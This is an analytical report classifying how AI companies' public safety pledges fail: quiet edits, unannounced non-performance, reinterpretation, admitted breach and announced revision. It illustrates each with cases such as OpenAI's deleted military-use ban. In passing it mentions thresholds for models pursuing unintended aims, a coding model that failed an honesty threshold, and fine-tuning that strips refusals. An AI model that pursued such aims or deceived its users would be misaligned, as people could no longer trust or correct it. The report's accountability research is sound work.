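# How AI lab pledges fail: silent lapse, reinterpretation and announced revision

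## What AI labs have pledged and where the pledges are written

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about how they will build and sell them. Between them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, xAI and Meta have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, hold back models they cannot make safe, and keep their systems out of certain uses. Governments asked for some of these promises and the companies volunteered the rest, but very few began as legal requirements. In this report, a pledge is a public statement, on which outsiders can reasonably rely, that a company will or will not do something.

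The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Pledges can fail in several ways. A company can delete a sentence from a web page without telling anyone, let a deadline pass, read a key word more narrowly than the public did, or announce a new policy. Which of these happens may depend a good deal on how the pledge was worded and where it was written.

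### The parts of a pledge

Any pledge can be broken into the same parts: who promises, what, under what condition, by when, in which document, to whom, and with what right to change it later. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing a risk analysis "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" (one that its own staff use) whose risks are significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public.

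| Part | In Anthropic's sentence |
|---|---|
| Who | Anthropic |
| What | Publish an analysis of that one model's risks |
| Condition | Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, either from pursuing aims its makers did not intend or from automating AI research |
| By when | 30 days after the determination |
| Document | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, section 3.1 |
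| To whom | The public |
| Right to amend | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints part of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences |

The 30 days run from a determination that Anthropic makes in private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether or when the period has started. Outsiders can check a neighbouring promise to publish a Risk Report, Anthropic's general account of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Anthropic published one in August 2026, so another is due by the end of February 2027.

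The strength of a pledge also depends on its verb. Anthropic says it "will" publish Risk Reports, but only that it "will strive" not to weaken its safety goals on the grounds that it cannot meet them. It calls those goals public targets and "not hard commitments". xAI's wording is weaker still. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes xAI as outlining thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company that says only that it may use a threshold has promised almost nothing, so it can hardly break the pledge.

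### From essays to mission statements

The least formal pledges are those that executives make in interviews or online posts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive at the end of November 2026, sets out principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he also used an essay to announce that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A personal essay usually has no version number or change log. If the author rewrites a paragraph, the old wording survives in press coverage and in any copies other people saved.

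Company web pages make it clearer that the company itself is speaking, but they are hardly more durable. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post listing guidelines for the safety evidence it thinks developers should have before a major training run continues. The company added that it expected the guidelines to evolve. Old versions of such pages often disappear. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed hundreds of company documents for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and noted that companies often remove documents from their sites or bury them several layers deep. One exception is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, a page that lists former safety goals with their original wording and target dates.

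Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. To everyone else, they work as a pledge that the company will not knowingly serve certain purposes. Anthropic revises its policy every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) summarised the changes on 8 October, and the new rules took effect on 12 November, which gave readers five weeks to object. But the summary is the company's own account, and readers need the old text to check it. Whether the old text stays online depends on the company.

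A mission statement is more solemn and much vaguer. OpenAI (2026) says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, "benefits all of humanity". This mission includes no date or condition, and it is hard to think of an event that would show OpenAI had broken it. Mission statements also seldom carry version numbers, and their earlier wordings survive mostly because companies quote them in dated documents. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the same mission in nearly the same words, so a reader can tell that it held steady over the fourteen months between the two documents.

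### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards those capabilities trigger. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December with one it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the early versions, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready before the next level of capability.

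A threshold is the level that triggers an obligation. OpenAI has two main thresholds in each area of risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* gave the Astra model that rating for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

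Other thresholds leave more to judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. A model could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the earlier pace was a ninefold gain a year, the threshold is a gain of about eighty-one-fold in a year.

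On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. He also shows that the call had been close in August, when Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted report. The November finding was about the pace of research rather than any one model, so it does not obviously start the 30-day period in the sentence discussed above, though an outsider who had read only a headline about the threshold could easily think it did.

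Frameworks also have the best paper trail, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) has kept every version since 1.0 on its policy page, with redlines (copies that mark every altered word) for several of them. As of May 2026, the page had redlines for the small updates (2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) but not for 2.0 or for 3.0, which the company called a comprehensive rewrite. The omission is understandable, since a redline of a rewrite would mark most of the text, but readers have to do the most work on the versions that changed most. The change log helps. According to its July 2026 entry, Anthropic must now give fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Previously it had to give them to all staff with regular clearance. An outside archive of AI policy documents, AGORA, has a copy of OpenAI's 2023 text.

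All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had a provision for updating them. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. These frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Some companies have responded by publishing a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while calling its Preparedness Framework the foundation.

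### The frameworks in force

| Company | Framework | Latest identified version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, dated 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | First published 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, listed in December 2025 |
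| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Listed in December 2025; probably superseded |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Listed in December 2025; possibly superseded |

The entries for Google, Meta and xAI come from METR's list and may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026 all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta very likely has a newer framework than the one METR lists, which covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, while the institute says Meta's framework includes provisions on loss of control.

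Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI considered its Preparedness Framework, most of it written in 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra. In September it was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices, and in November it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. No version 3 of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

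METR's list also includes Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published a full framework by June 2026.

### System cards

A framework is a plan, and the evidence that a company followed it for a particular model mostly comes from the system card (some companies say model card), a document published with the model that reports its tests, limits and safeguards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

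A card is much more useful if it comes out on the day of release, because customers can read it before they build on the model and outside researchers can challenge a weak test while the company may still act on the criticism. If the card comes out a month later, people have already used the model for a month while only the developer had seen an assessment of its dangers. Lateness is also one of the few failures that outsiders can establish without inside knowledge, by comparing the card's publication date with the model's release date. Anthropic's Risk Reports differ from cards in that each covers all the company's publicly deployed models together, and the company says it will not publish one with each release.

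### Commitments made to governments

The most formal pledges are those companies have made jointly to governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen. The signatories promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer detection. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

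The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company that trails the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. The text for the September signatories used each company's own most advanced model as the threshold, which covers far more models. The July text also does not specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each release. The first reading covers nearly every later flagship, while the second covers only those more powerful than everything else on the market.

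Both wordings are still on record, and no single company can rewrite them. Enforcement is another matter. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. When they scored the sixteen on public evidence up to the end of 2024, the average was 53%, and on the security of model weights it was 17%. Those numbers need care, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, and a company may well guard its weights without describing how. (A further White House accord followed in September 2026.)

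Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, and to define in them the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Some signatories published a framework late, and some did not publish one. The British government put the text of the commitments online, but each company sets its own thresholds in a framework that it can amend.

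### What counts as failure

A pledge has failed when it no longer governs conduct in a case it was made for, however small the breach. Anthropic once finished a round of model evaluations three days later than its own policy allowed. It reported the delay itself and judged the risk minimal, but the delay still counts as a failure under this definition.

A pledge can look as if it has failed when the company has kept it or when it has expired under its own terms. Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of the target date, and removed it from its list of goals that month because it had been met. The White House commitments would expire if regulation on the same issues replaced them.

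A pledge may also never have been triggered. Until OpenAI rated a model Critical, its rules for releasing such a model did not apply, and it would have been wrong to count them as kept or broken. This exemption holds only while the pledge is in force. If a company withdraws its promise to pause, the promise has failed even if the dangerous model does not exist yet, because it will no longer apply when the model is built.

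## Three questions that tell the modes of failure apart

Once a pledge has failed, three questions are enough to work out how:

1. Has the public text changed?
2. Does the company's conduct depart from the text as the public was led to read it?
3. Did the company give notice?

Notice means a statement, made no later than the change, that identifies what is changing in the pledge. If the company acts differently but leaves the wording the same, there is no new wording to announce, so the question is instead how the company accounts for its conduct. It can stay silent about the departure, claim that it complied under a weaker reading of the words, or report the departure. The answers to the three questions give five modes of failure, where a mode is the way a pledge stops governing conduct, whatever the reason.

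| Has the text changed? | Does conduct depart from it? | Did the company give notice? | Mode of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is weaker or gone | Either way | No | Quiet edit |
| Yes, it is weaker or gone | Either way | Yes | Announced revision |
| No | Yes | No, and it does not volunteer the fact | Unannounced non-performance |
| No | Yes | No, it claims to comply on a weaker reading | Reinterpretation |
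| No | Yes | Yes, it reports the departure itself | Admitted breach |

Quiet edits and unannounced non-performance are both silent lapses, because the pledge stops governing conduct and the company does not say so.

The first two rows don't depend on how a company behaves. A company that deletes a promise has released itself from it, even if it goes on behaving as before. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allow that some weakened frameworks may reflect a change in what a company discloses rather than in what it does. Such a company may be as careful as ever, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the promises it dropped.

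### One invented pledge, five failures

Suppose a developer's website says, "We will publish a safety report on the day of each major release", and the company releases a new model on 3 March. The pledge is similar to a requirement in California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

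In a quiet edit, the company removes the words "on the day" from the page in February and publishes its report in April. A first-time visitor to the page would think the company had kept its promise. To catch the edit, an observer needs dated copies of the page from before and after, and must then check whether the company announced the change. Volunteers have kept such copies in Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection, which checked the terms of 48 generative AI services twice a day from September 2023 to December 2025, often enough to date an edit to within about twelve hours. Version numbers are weaker evidence. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of safety frameworks and found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label, though most of the differences were trivial.

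If the failure is unannounced non-performance, the page still carries the full sentence on 3 March, customers can already use the model, and there is no report. It appears on 24 March without any comment on the delay, or it never appears. The proof is mostly a matter of dates: the launch announcement, the first archived copy of the report, and a copy of the unchanged pledge. (The date printed on the report is less reliable, since a company can finish a document weeks before putting it online.)

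Now suppose there is no report and a spokesperson says the new model is only a "preview", so it does not count as a major release. This is a reinterpretation if the public had good reason to read the phrase more broadly, for example because the company had published reports for its last two previews or had called this model its most important of the year in its launch post. The observer needs those earlier documents as well as the spokesperson's statement. Defining "major release" in the pledge would have left much less room for reinterpretation. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and the only exemption is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A preview sold to ordinary customers would almost certainly count as deployed. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*,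 reported concern in civil society that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through a new way of releasing models.

In an announced revision, the company posts on 20 February that from 1 March it will publish its reports within 30 days after a model's release. The post quotes the old and new sentences and gives the company's reasons. Customers still get the model before the report, but they know this in advance. The dated post and the two versions of the page prove that the company announced the change before it took effect.

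An admitted breach leaves the published commitment unchanged. In its launch post on 3 March, the company says that the report is not ready, that it has missed its own commitment, and that it will publish the report on 17 March. The promise still applies to the next model. The company's statement proves the breach, but only as much of it as the company chose to admit. Anthropic did something similar in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it reported late evaluations and a lack of clarity about where to record changes to provisional tests.

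A company may discover its own breach only after it happens, so it would be unreasonable to require an admission beforehand. But the company does have to admit the breach before outsiders expose it. If the invented company waits until a journalist calls to admit that the report is missing, the failure is unannounced non-performance.

### Evading, ignoring and changing the rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, uses a simpler division. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the project's cases by whether the company evaded the rules, ignored them or changed them.

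Evading mostly corresponds to reinterpretation in the table. In one of Gallagher's examples, OpenAI rated a coding model High for cybersecurity, then argued that certain safeguards did not apply because the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Her other example is harder to classify. Google said that an updated reasoning mode ran on an existing model, so the existing evaluations covered it. Gallagher suspects, from a release a week later, that the mode was running on a new model. If she is right, Google's answer was factually wrong and no interpretation of the promise could justify it, so the case is unannounced non-performance.

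"Ignoring" a pledge sounds like failing to keep it without saying so. That fits one of the xAI examples reasonably well, since the company published its full framework six months after the deadline. It doesn't fit the other, in which xAI released a coding model that failed the honesty threshold in its own framework, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Like OpenAI, xAI left the text unchanged and claimed that it did not cover the case. Gallagher may have separated the two companies because xAI's excuse seems weaker. That's a fair criticism of xAI, but observers who sort cases by the quality of the excuse will often disagree about where a case belongs.

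The bigger difference is over changing the rules, because Gallagher's category includes changes made with or without notice. She puts Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause there. Anthropic announced that revision, and Zhu counts more than 14,000 words in its account of the changes. If a company deleted the same promise from a web page without notice, that would belong in the same category. This matters little in Gallagher's essay, since both of her examples involve documents that Anthropic published openly, but it would make any count of how often companies hide their changes unreliable.

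Gallagher's second example of changing the rules is the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate and thinner document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. She objects that Anthropic's detailed promises stayed voluntary while the legally binding ones were vague. That may well be a good objection to how the law works, but the existing policy stayed in force, so no pledge failed when Anthropic published the new document.

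Others have also failed to distinguish quiet changes from open ones. The Future of Life Institute's index grouped Anthropic and three other developers under one label, "moving the goalposts", and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) summarised the finding as companies having "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. "Quietly" is wrong for Anthropic's revision of its promise to pause. Anthropic argued for that revision at length in public, which is why Stelling and colleagues contrast it with other developers' unexplained edits.

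### Rules for borderline cases

Some notices are public, but hardly anyone sees them. Meta put the change log for its 2026 framework on page 44 of a PDF, though the log clearly shows that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In this report, a notice counts if someone who returns to the pledge can find it from there, by reading on or following a link, without special access, and Meta's log meets that test.

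A message to a regulator does not count as proper notice, because it may leave everyone else uninformed. Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice, for example, commit to notifying the EU's AI Office of their frameworks. A line in a securities filing does not count either if the pledge's own page does not link to it, and neither does a post from an employee's personal account. Giving proper notice on a web page is not difficult. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists its own updates, each with a date and a line of explanation.

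Posting the new text is not enough to announce a revision, because readers cannot see what it replaced. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, gave a related warning about terms of service in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). Consumer Finance Monitor, in *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive practice* (2024), took it to mean that just updating a privacy policy may not give consumers enough notice. When Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* questioned whether Anthropic could update its policy at any time, a spokesperson pointed to its formal process for approving changes. That process bears on whether Anthropic was entitled to make a change, but it does not inform the public of the change.

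When a company gives notice of a change late, the change is unannounced until then. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for it. A company could therefore weaken its framework on the first of the month, publish the new version and its justification on the twenty-ninth, and comply with the law even though the change went unannounced for four weeks.

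A company may announce a change but describe it misleadingly. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", without a figure, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader would probably think the threshold had become more precise. A change counts as announced only if the notice lets a reader tell which promise changed and whether it became weaker. Otherwise it is a quiet edit, even if the company wrote a blog post about the revision.

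The share of changes that count as silent depends heavily on this rule. Zhu examined 392 material changes in eight revisions for which the developer had published some account. The accounts omitted 118 changes. For another 134, they mentioned the promise or the general class of promise but not the direction or substance of the change. So 30% of the changes were silent by a lenient standard and 64% by a strict one. The strict standard is hard on a company that has honestly summarised a long rewrite, but it matches what a reader could learn from the account.

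A single revision can also combine several modes, so each promise needs to be classified separately. Suppose the invented company announces that reports will now come within 30 days, but also changes "each major release" to "each flagship release" without mentioning it. The delay is an announced revision and the narrower scope is a quiet edit. If a sentence becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, for example by adding an outside expert's review but delaying the report by a month, the gain does not cancel the loss. Zhu's coding rules treat these mixed changes as weakenings and flag them. Moving a promise to another document also counts as a weakening, unless the new document is equally binding and the old one refers to it.

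A revision that only strengthens a pledge is not a failure, even if the company forgets to announce it, because the new wording doesn't release the company from anything. Suppose the invented company extends its promise from major releases to all releases. It is bound by the new wording from then on, so if it skips the report for a minor update in May, it has broken the stronger pledge.

Finally, one pledge may fail several times. Suppose the report for the March model is three weeks late, and the company admits this when asked. In June it releases another model without a report and calls it a preview. In August someone changes "major release" to "full release" on the page, and in October the company announces a new policy. An observer should date each event and classify it separately, with the late report as unannounced non-performance, the "preview" label as reinterpretation, the wording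 change as a quiet edit, and the new policy as an announced revision. If a count allows only one label, it should be the earliest, because that was when the company first stopped following the pledge. The March failure still counts as unannounced after the October announcement.

The company's first public account of an event determines the mode of failure. Almost every reinterpretation begins with a period of silence before anyone asks, so if that silence counted as a separate failure, almost no cases would be classed as reinterpretation. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework for any major model since May. OpenAI answered that it was confident it complied with the law, and that the document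 explained how its existing practices fit the regulations. This is a reinterpretation if the pledge covered publishing the tiers, but there may have been no failure if it covered only assigning them and OpenAI did so privately.

### Are these only degrees of publicity?

One could object that the five modes are points on a scale from secret to open. This has some merit for changes to the text. Notice comes in degrees, as the large group of half-announced changes in Zhu's data shows, and where to draw the line between a quiet edit and an announced revision is partly a matter of choice.

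The other modes do not fit on the line, because a reinterpretation can be more public than an announced revision. A spokesperson who tells a national newspaper that a preview is not a major release has probably reached more people than any change log. The two modes differ in whether the original wording stays in place. After a reinterpretation it does, and critics can go on quoting it against the company, whereas an announced revision replaces it. The two kinds of silent lapse differ in the same way, since unannounced non-performance leaves the broken promise on display and a quiet edit removes the evidence from the place where most people would look.

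The three modes also have different legal consequences under SB 53. A developer that breaks a promise in its published framework violates the law, even if it admits the failure, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million according to Forlini. It can lawfully revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its justification on time. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer accused of misleading the public with a reinterpretation would presumably rely on that exemption.

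### Does classification require guessing at intent?

None of the three questions is about motive, which outsiders rarely know. Although words like "quiet" suggest stealth, an edit is quiet here whether a web designer dropped a sentence while tidying the site or an executive wanted it gone before a launch. Zhu likewise treats silence as a property of the public record that implies nothing about intent.

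The harder part is deciding how "the public was led to read" a pledge. Documents can provide evidence of this without any guessing about what readers thought. The relevant evidence is how the pledge defines its terms, what the company said when it made the promise, and how it behaved in earlier cases. Sometimes this evidence is insufficient. If the invented company had never released a preview before and had never explained "major", nobody could show that it had promised a report for previews. The fair conclusion would be that the pledge was vague, and the case should stay out of the count.

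Judgments about notice also leave some room for disagreement. Zhu had two other AI models independently code a sample of the changes. Where the question of notice arose, they matched his final codes 94% of the time on whether a change was silent, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate full from partial announcement. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, so these figures show that the rules are fairly stable, but not whether other people would apply them the same way.

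Outsiders cannot see some conduct at all. If the pledge had been to run certain tests before training began, they could not tell a kept promise from a silent lapse until the company, an auditor or an employee disclosed what happened.

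## Quiet edits to web pages and policies

A quiet edit, in which a company weakens or removes a pledge without announcing it, is probably the hardest failure to see. Customers can notice that a report is missing, but an edited page looks complete. Outsiders mostly find these edits by comparing copies of the page saved at different times.

### How outsiders find an edit

Sometimes a reader remembers the old wording and looks it up in a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages at irregular intervals. That works for well-known sentences, but to catch other edits, outsiders need software that downloads a page on a schedule, compares its text with the last stored copy and flags the sentences that differ. A person then reads those sentences and decides whether the change matters.

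Several groups have done some of this work, including Open Terms Archive, whose collection covered 141 documents. In March 2026, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab announced Transparency Hub, a website that automatically downloads companies' updated policies and lets users compare versions (ASML, 2026). It also uses AI to check the quality of each new capture, which is useful because a faulty download can look like a deletion. The Midas Project posts the changes and apparent violations it finds on Watchtower, a public dashboard (Gallagher).

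Many alerts are trivial. ConductAtlas (2026), a monitoring service, logged a change to OpenAI's usage policies in June 2026 that only removed a list of interface languages from the top of the document. The change it logged in May also concerned the language menu. With each stored version, ConductAtlas publishes what appears to be a hash, a string of characters computed from the file. A hash lets others confirm that nobody has altered the stored copy. But editing a menu changes the hash just as deleting a promise would, so someone still has to read the text.

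### What copies can and cannot date

Stored copies show only that an edit happened between the last copy with the old text and the first copy with the new. For the June change, ConductAtlas had copies from 23 May and 25 June. It reports that OpenAI updated the policy on 25 June, but the copies are equally consistent with an edit on 24 May, unless the service also checked the page in between and found no change. A 33-day gap can be too long to show whether a company weakened a promise before or after a launch. ConductAtlas took its first copy on 11 May 2026, so its copies cannot reveal earlier edits.

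An archived copy also records only what one visitor would have seen from one place. Open Terms Archive fetched its pages from a server in London, and a company can show different text to visitors in other countries. The copy may also omit text that appears only when a visitor clicks to open it, so a promise can seem to have been deleted when the company has only moved it into a collapsed section.

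An observer also cannot tell from copies of a page whether the company gave notice elsewhere, so he or she still has to follow the page's links and check when any explanation appeared.

### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later, and The Decoder published screenshots of both versions. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until The Intercept found it.

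OpenAI first said it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable", and that a principle like not harming others was broad but easy to grasp. Its spokesperson declined to say whether the new wording ruled out all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

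That second answer is the best evidence that the rewrite changed the substance of the policy. OpenAI evidently thought the old wording stood in the way of work it wanted to discuss. It described the rewrite as clearer, but nobody could tell from that description that a ban had disappeared, so this counts as a quiet edit.

How much the edit allowed is less clear. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom The Intercept consulted, thought the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support military operations as long as the work did not include developing weapons, narrowly defined. Platformer's *What is OpenAI going to do when the truth comes out?* discusses a later example, citing a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was taking part in a competition to develop voice-control software for drones, and raises the question of whether that fits a policy against building weapons.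 The old ban on military uses would have made the question much easier to answer.

The ban may never have been very strong. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. Still, while the words were on the page, critics could quote them against any military contract OpenAI signed.

### Anthropic's White House commitments

Anthropic's website has a page that tracks its voluntary commitments. When the page launched, MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reported that it detailed 72 promises from the previous 16 months. By early March 2025 the company had renamed it the Transparency Hub, and the Midas Project noticed that the 2023 commitments to the White House were missing. These included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination.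 People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that related promises about AI-generated sexual images remained.

The timing of the removal looked bad because the commitments dated from the Biden administration, and President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the Midas Project's posts that "This isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional. He didn't say that in the words it quotes but, more importantly, he did say that Anthropic still considered itself bound by the commitments.

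Anthropic restored the general White House commitments of 2023 at some point in the next six months. A version of its hub dated 28 August lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025). The restoration was limited, because most sections end with a list of related commitments and none of those lists includes the White House ones. Readers also have to open the linked documents to find the individual promises.

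Anthropic quietly edited its page, but the pledge itself seems to have survived. Anthropic could not release itself from a joint text by deleting its own summary, and it said publicly that it still followed the commitments. If Clark had not replied, the deletion would have been a reason to suspect, but not proof, that Anthropic was withdrawing.

Later edits to the hub should be easier to trace, because the version updated on 23 July shows its date and links to archived content for each half-year since January 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). This is a better record than most company pages provide, but if each archive holds only one copy, readers could still miss that a promise was removed in March and restored in May.

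### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990, which the public can read. Old returns stay available, so a nonprofit cannot quietly replace last year's wording. The forms come out late, though, and OpenAI's return for 2024 did not appear until November 2025.

In its 2022 and 2023 tax returns, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, the mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) then listed the wording in every return since 2016.

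Gioino writes that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the texts she reproduces show it only from 2022. Before that, OpenAI wrote of helping the world build "safe AI technology" or of deploying such technology responsibly. The 2024 return is therefore the first that doesn't mention safety, which still supports Ebrahim's main point. OpenAI had removed a more concrete statement years earlier. In 2016 and 2017 it told the tax authorities that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but that sentence was gone by the return for 2020.

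According to Gioino, OpenAI had addressed the rewording when it announced its restructuring into a more conventional company. It said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". Nearly the same sentence was already in OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework seven months before the tax return came out.

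OpenAI's defence is partly right, because the company publicly explained that it had rephrased the mission and kept safety in its account of how it would pursue it. But OpenAI did not mention in the quoted explanation that it had removed "safely" or the phrase about financial return, and the tax return does not link to that explanation. If the mission is a pledge, this is a quiet edit with a partial explanation elsewhere.

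The mission statement is a weak pledge, though, because even with "safely" it included no test that OpenAI could fail. Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it. His concern is reasonable, but dropping "safely" from a statement of purpose is not comparable to deleting a ban on military use.

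### Changes missing from the summary of a revision

A company can also announce a new version of a policy and leave one of the weakened promises out of its summary. Anyone with both versions can find the change, but most people will read only the summary. This seems to be common in safety frameworks, judging by the omissions Zhu counted.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework may be an example of a quiet edit. The larger changes were easy to find. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the less prominent change that the framework no longer required safety tests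 of fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can make the model much better at a narrow task, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Tests of the original model may therefore understate what it could do for someone who can fine-tune it.

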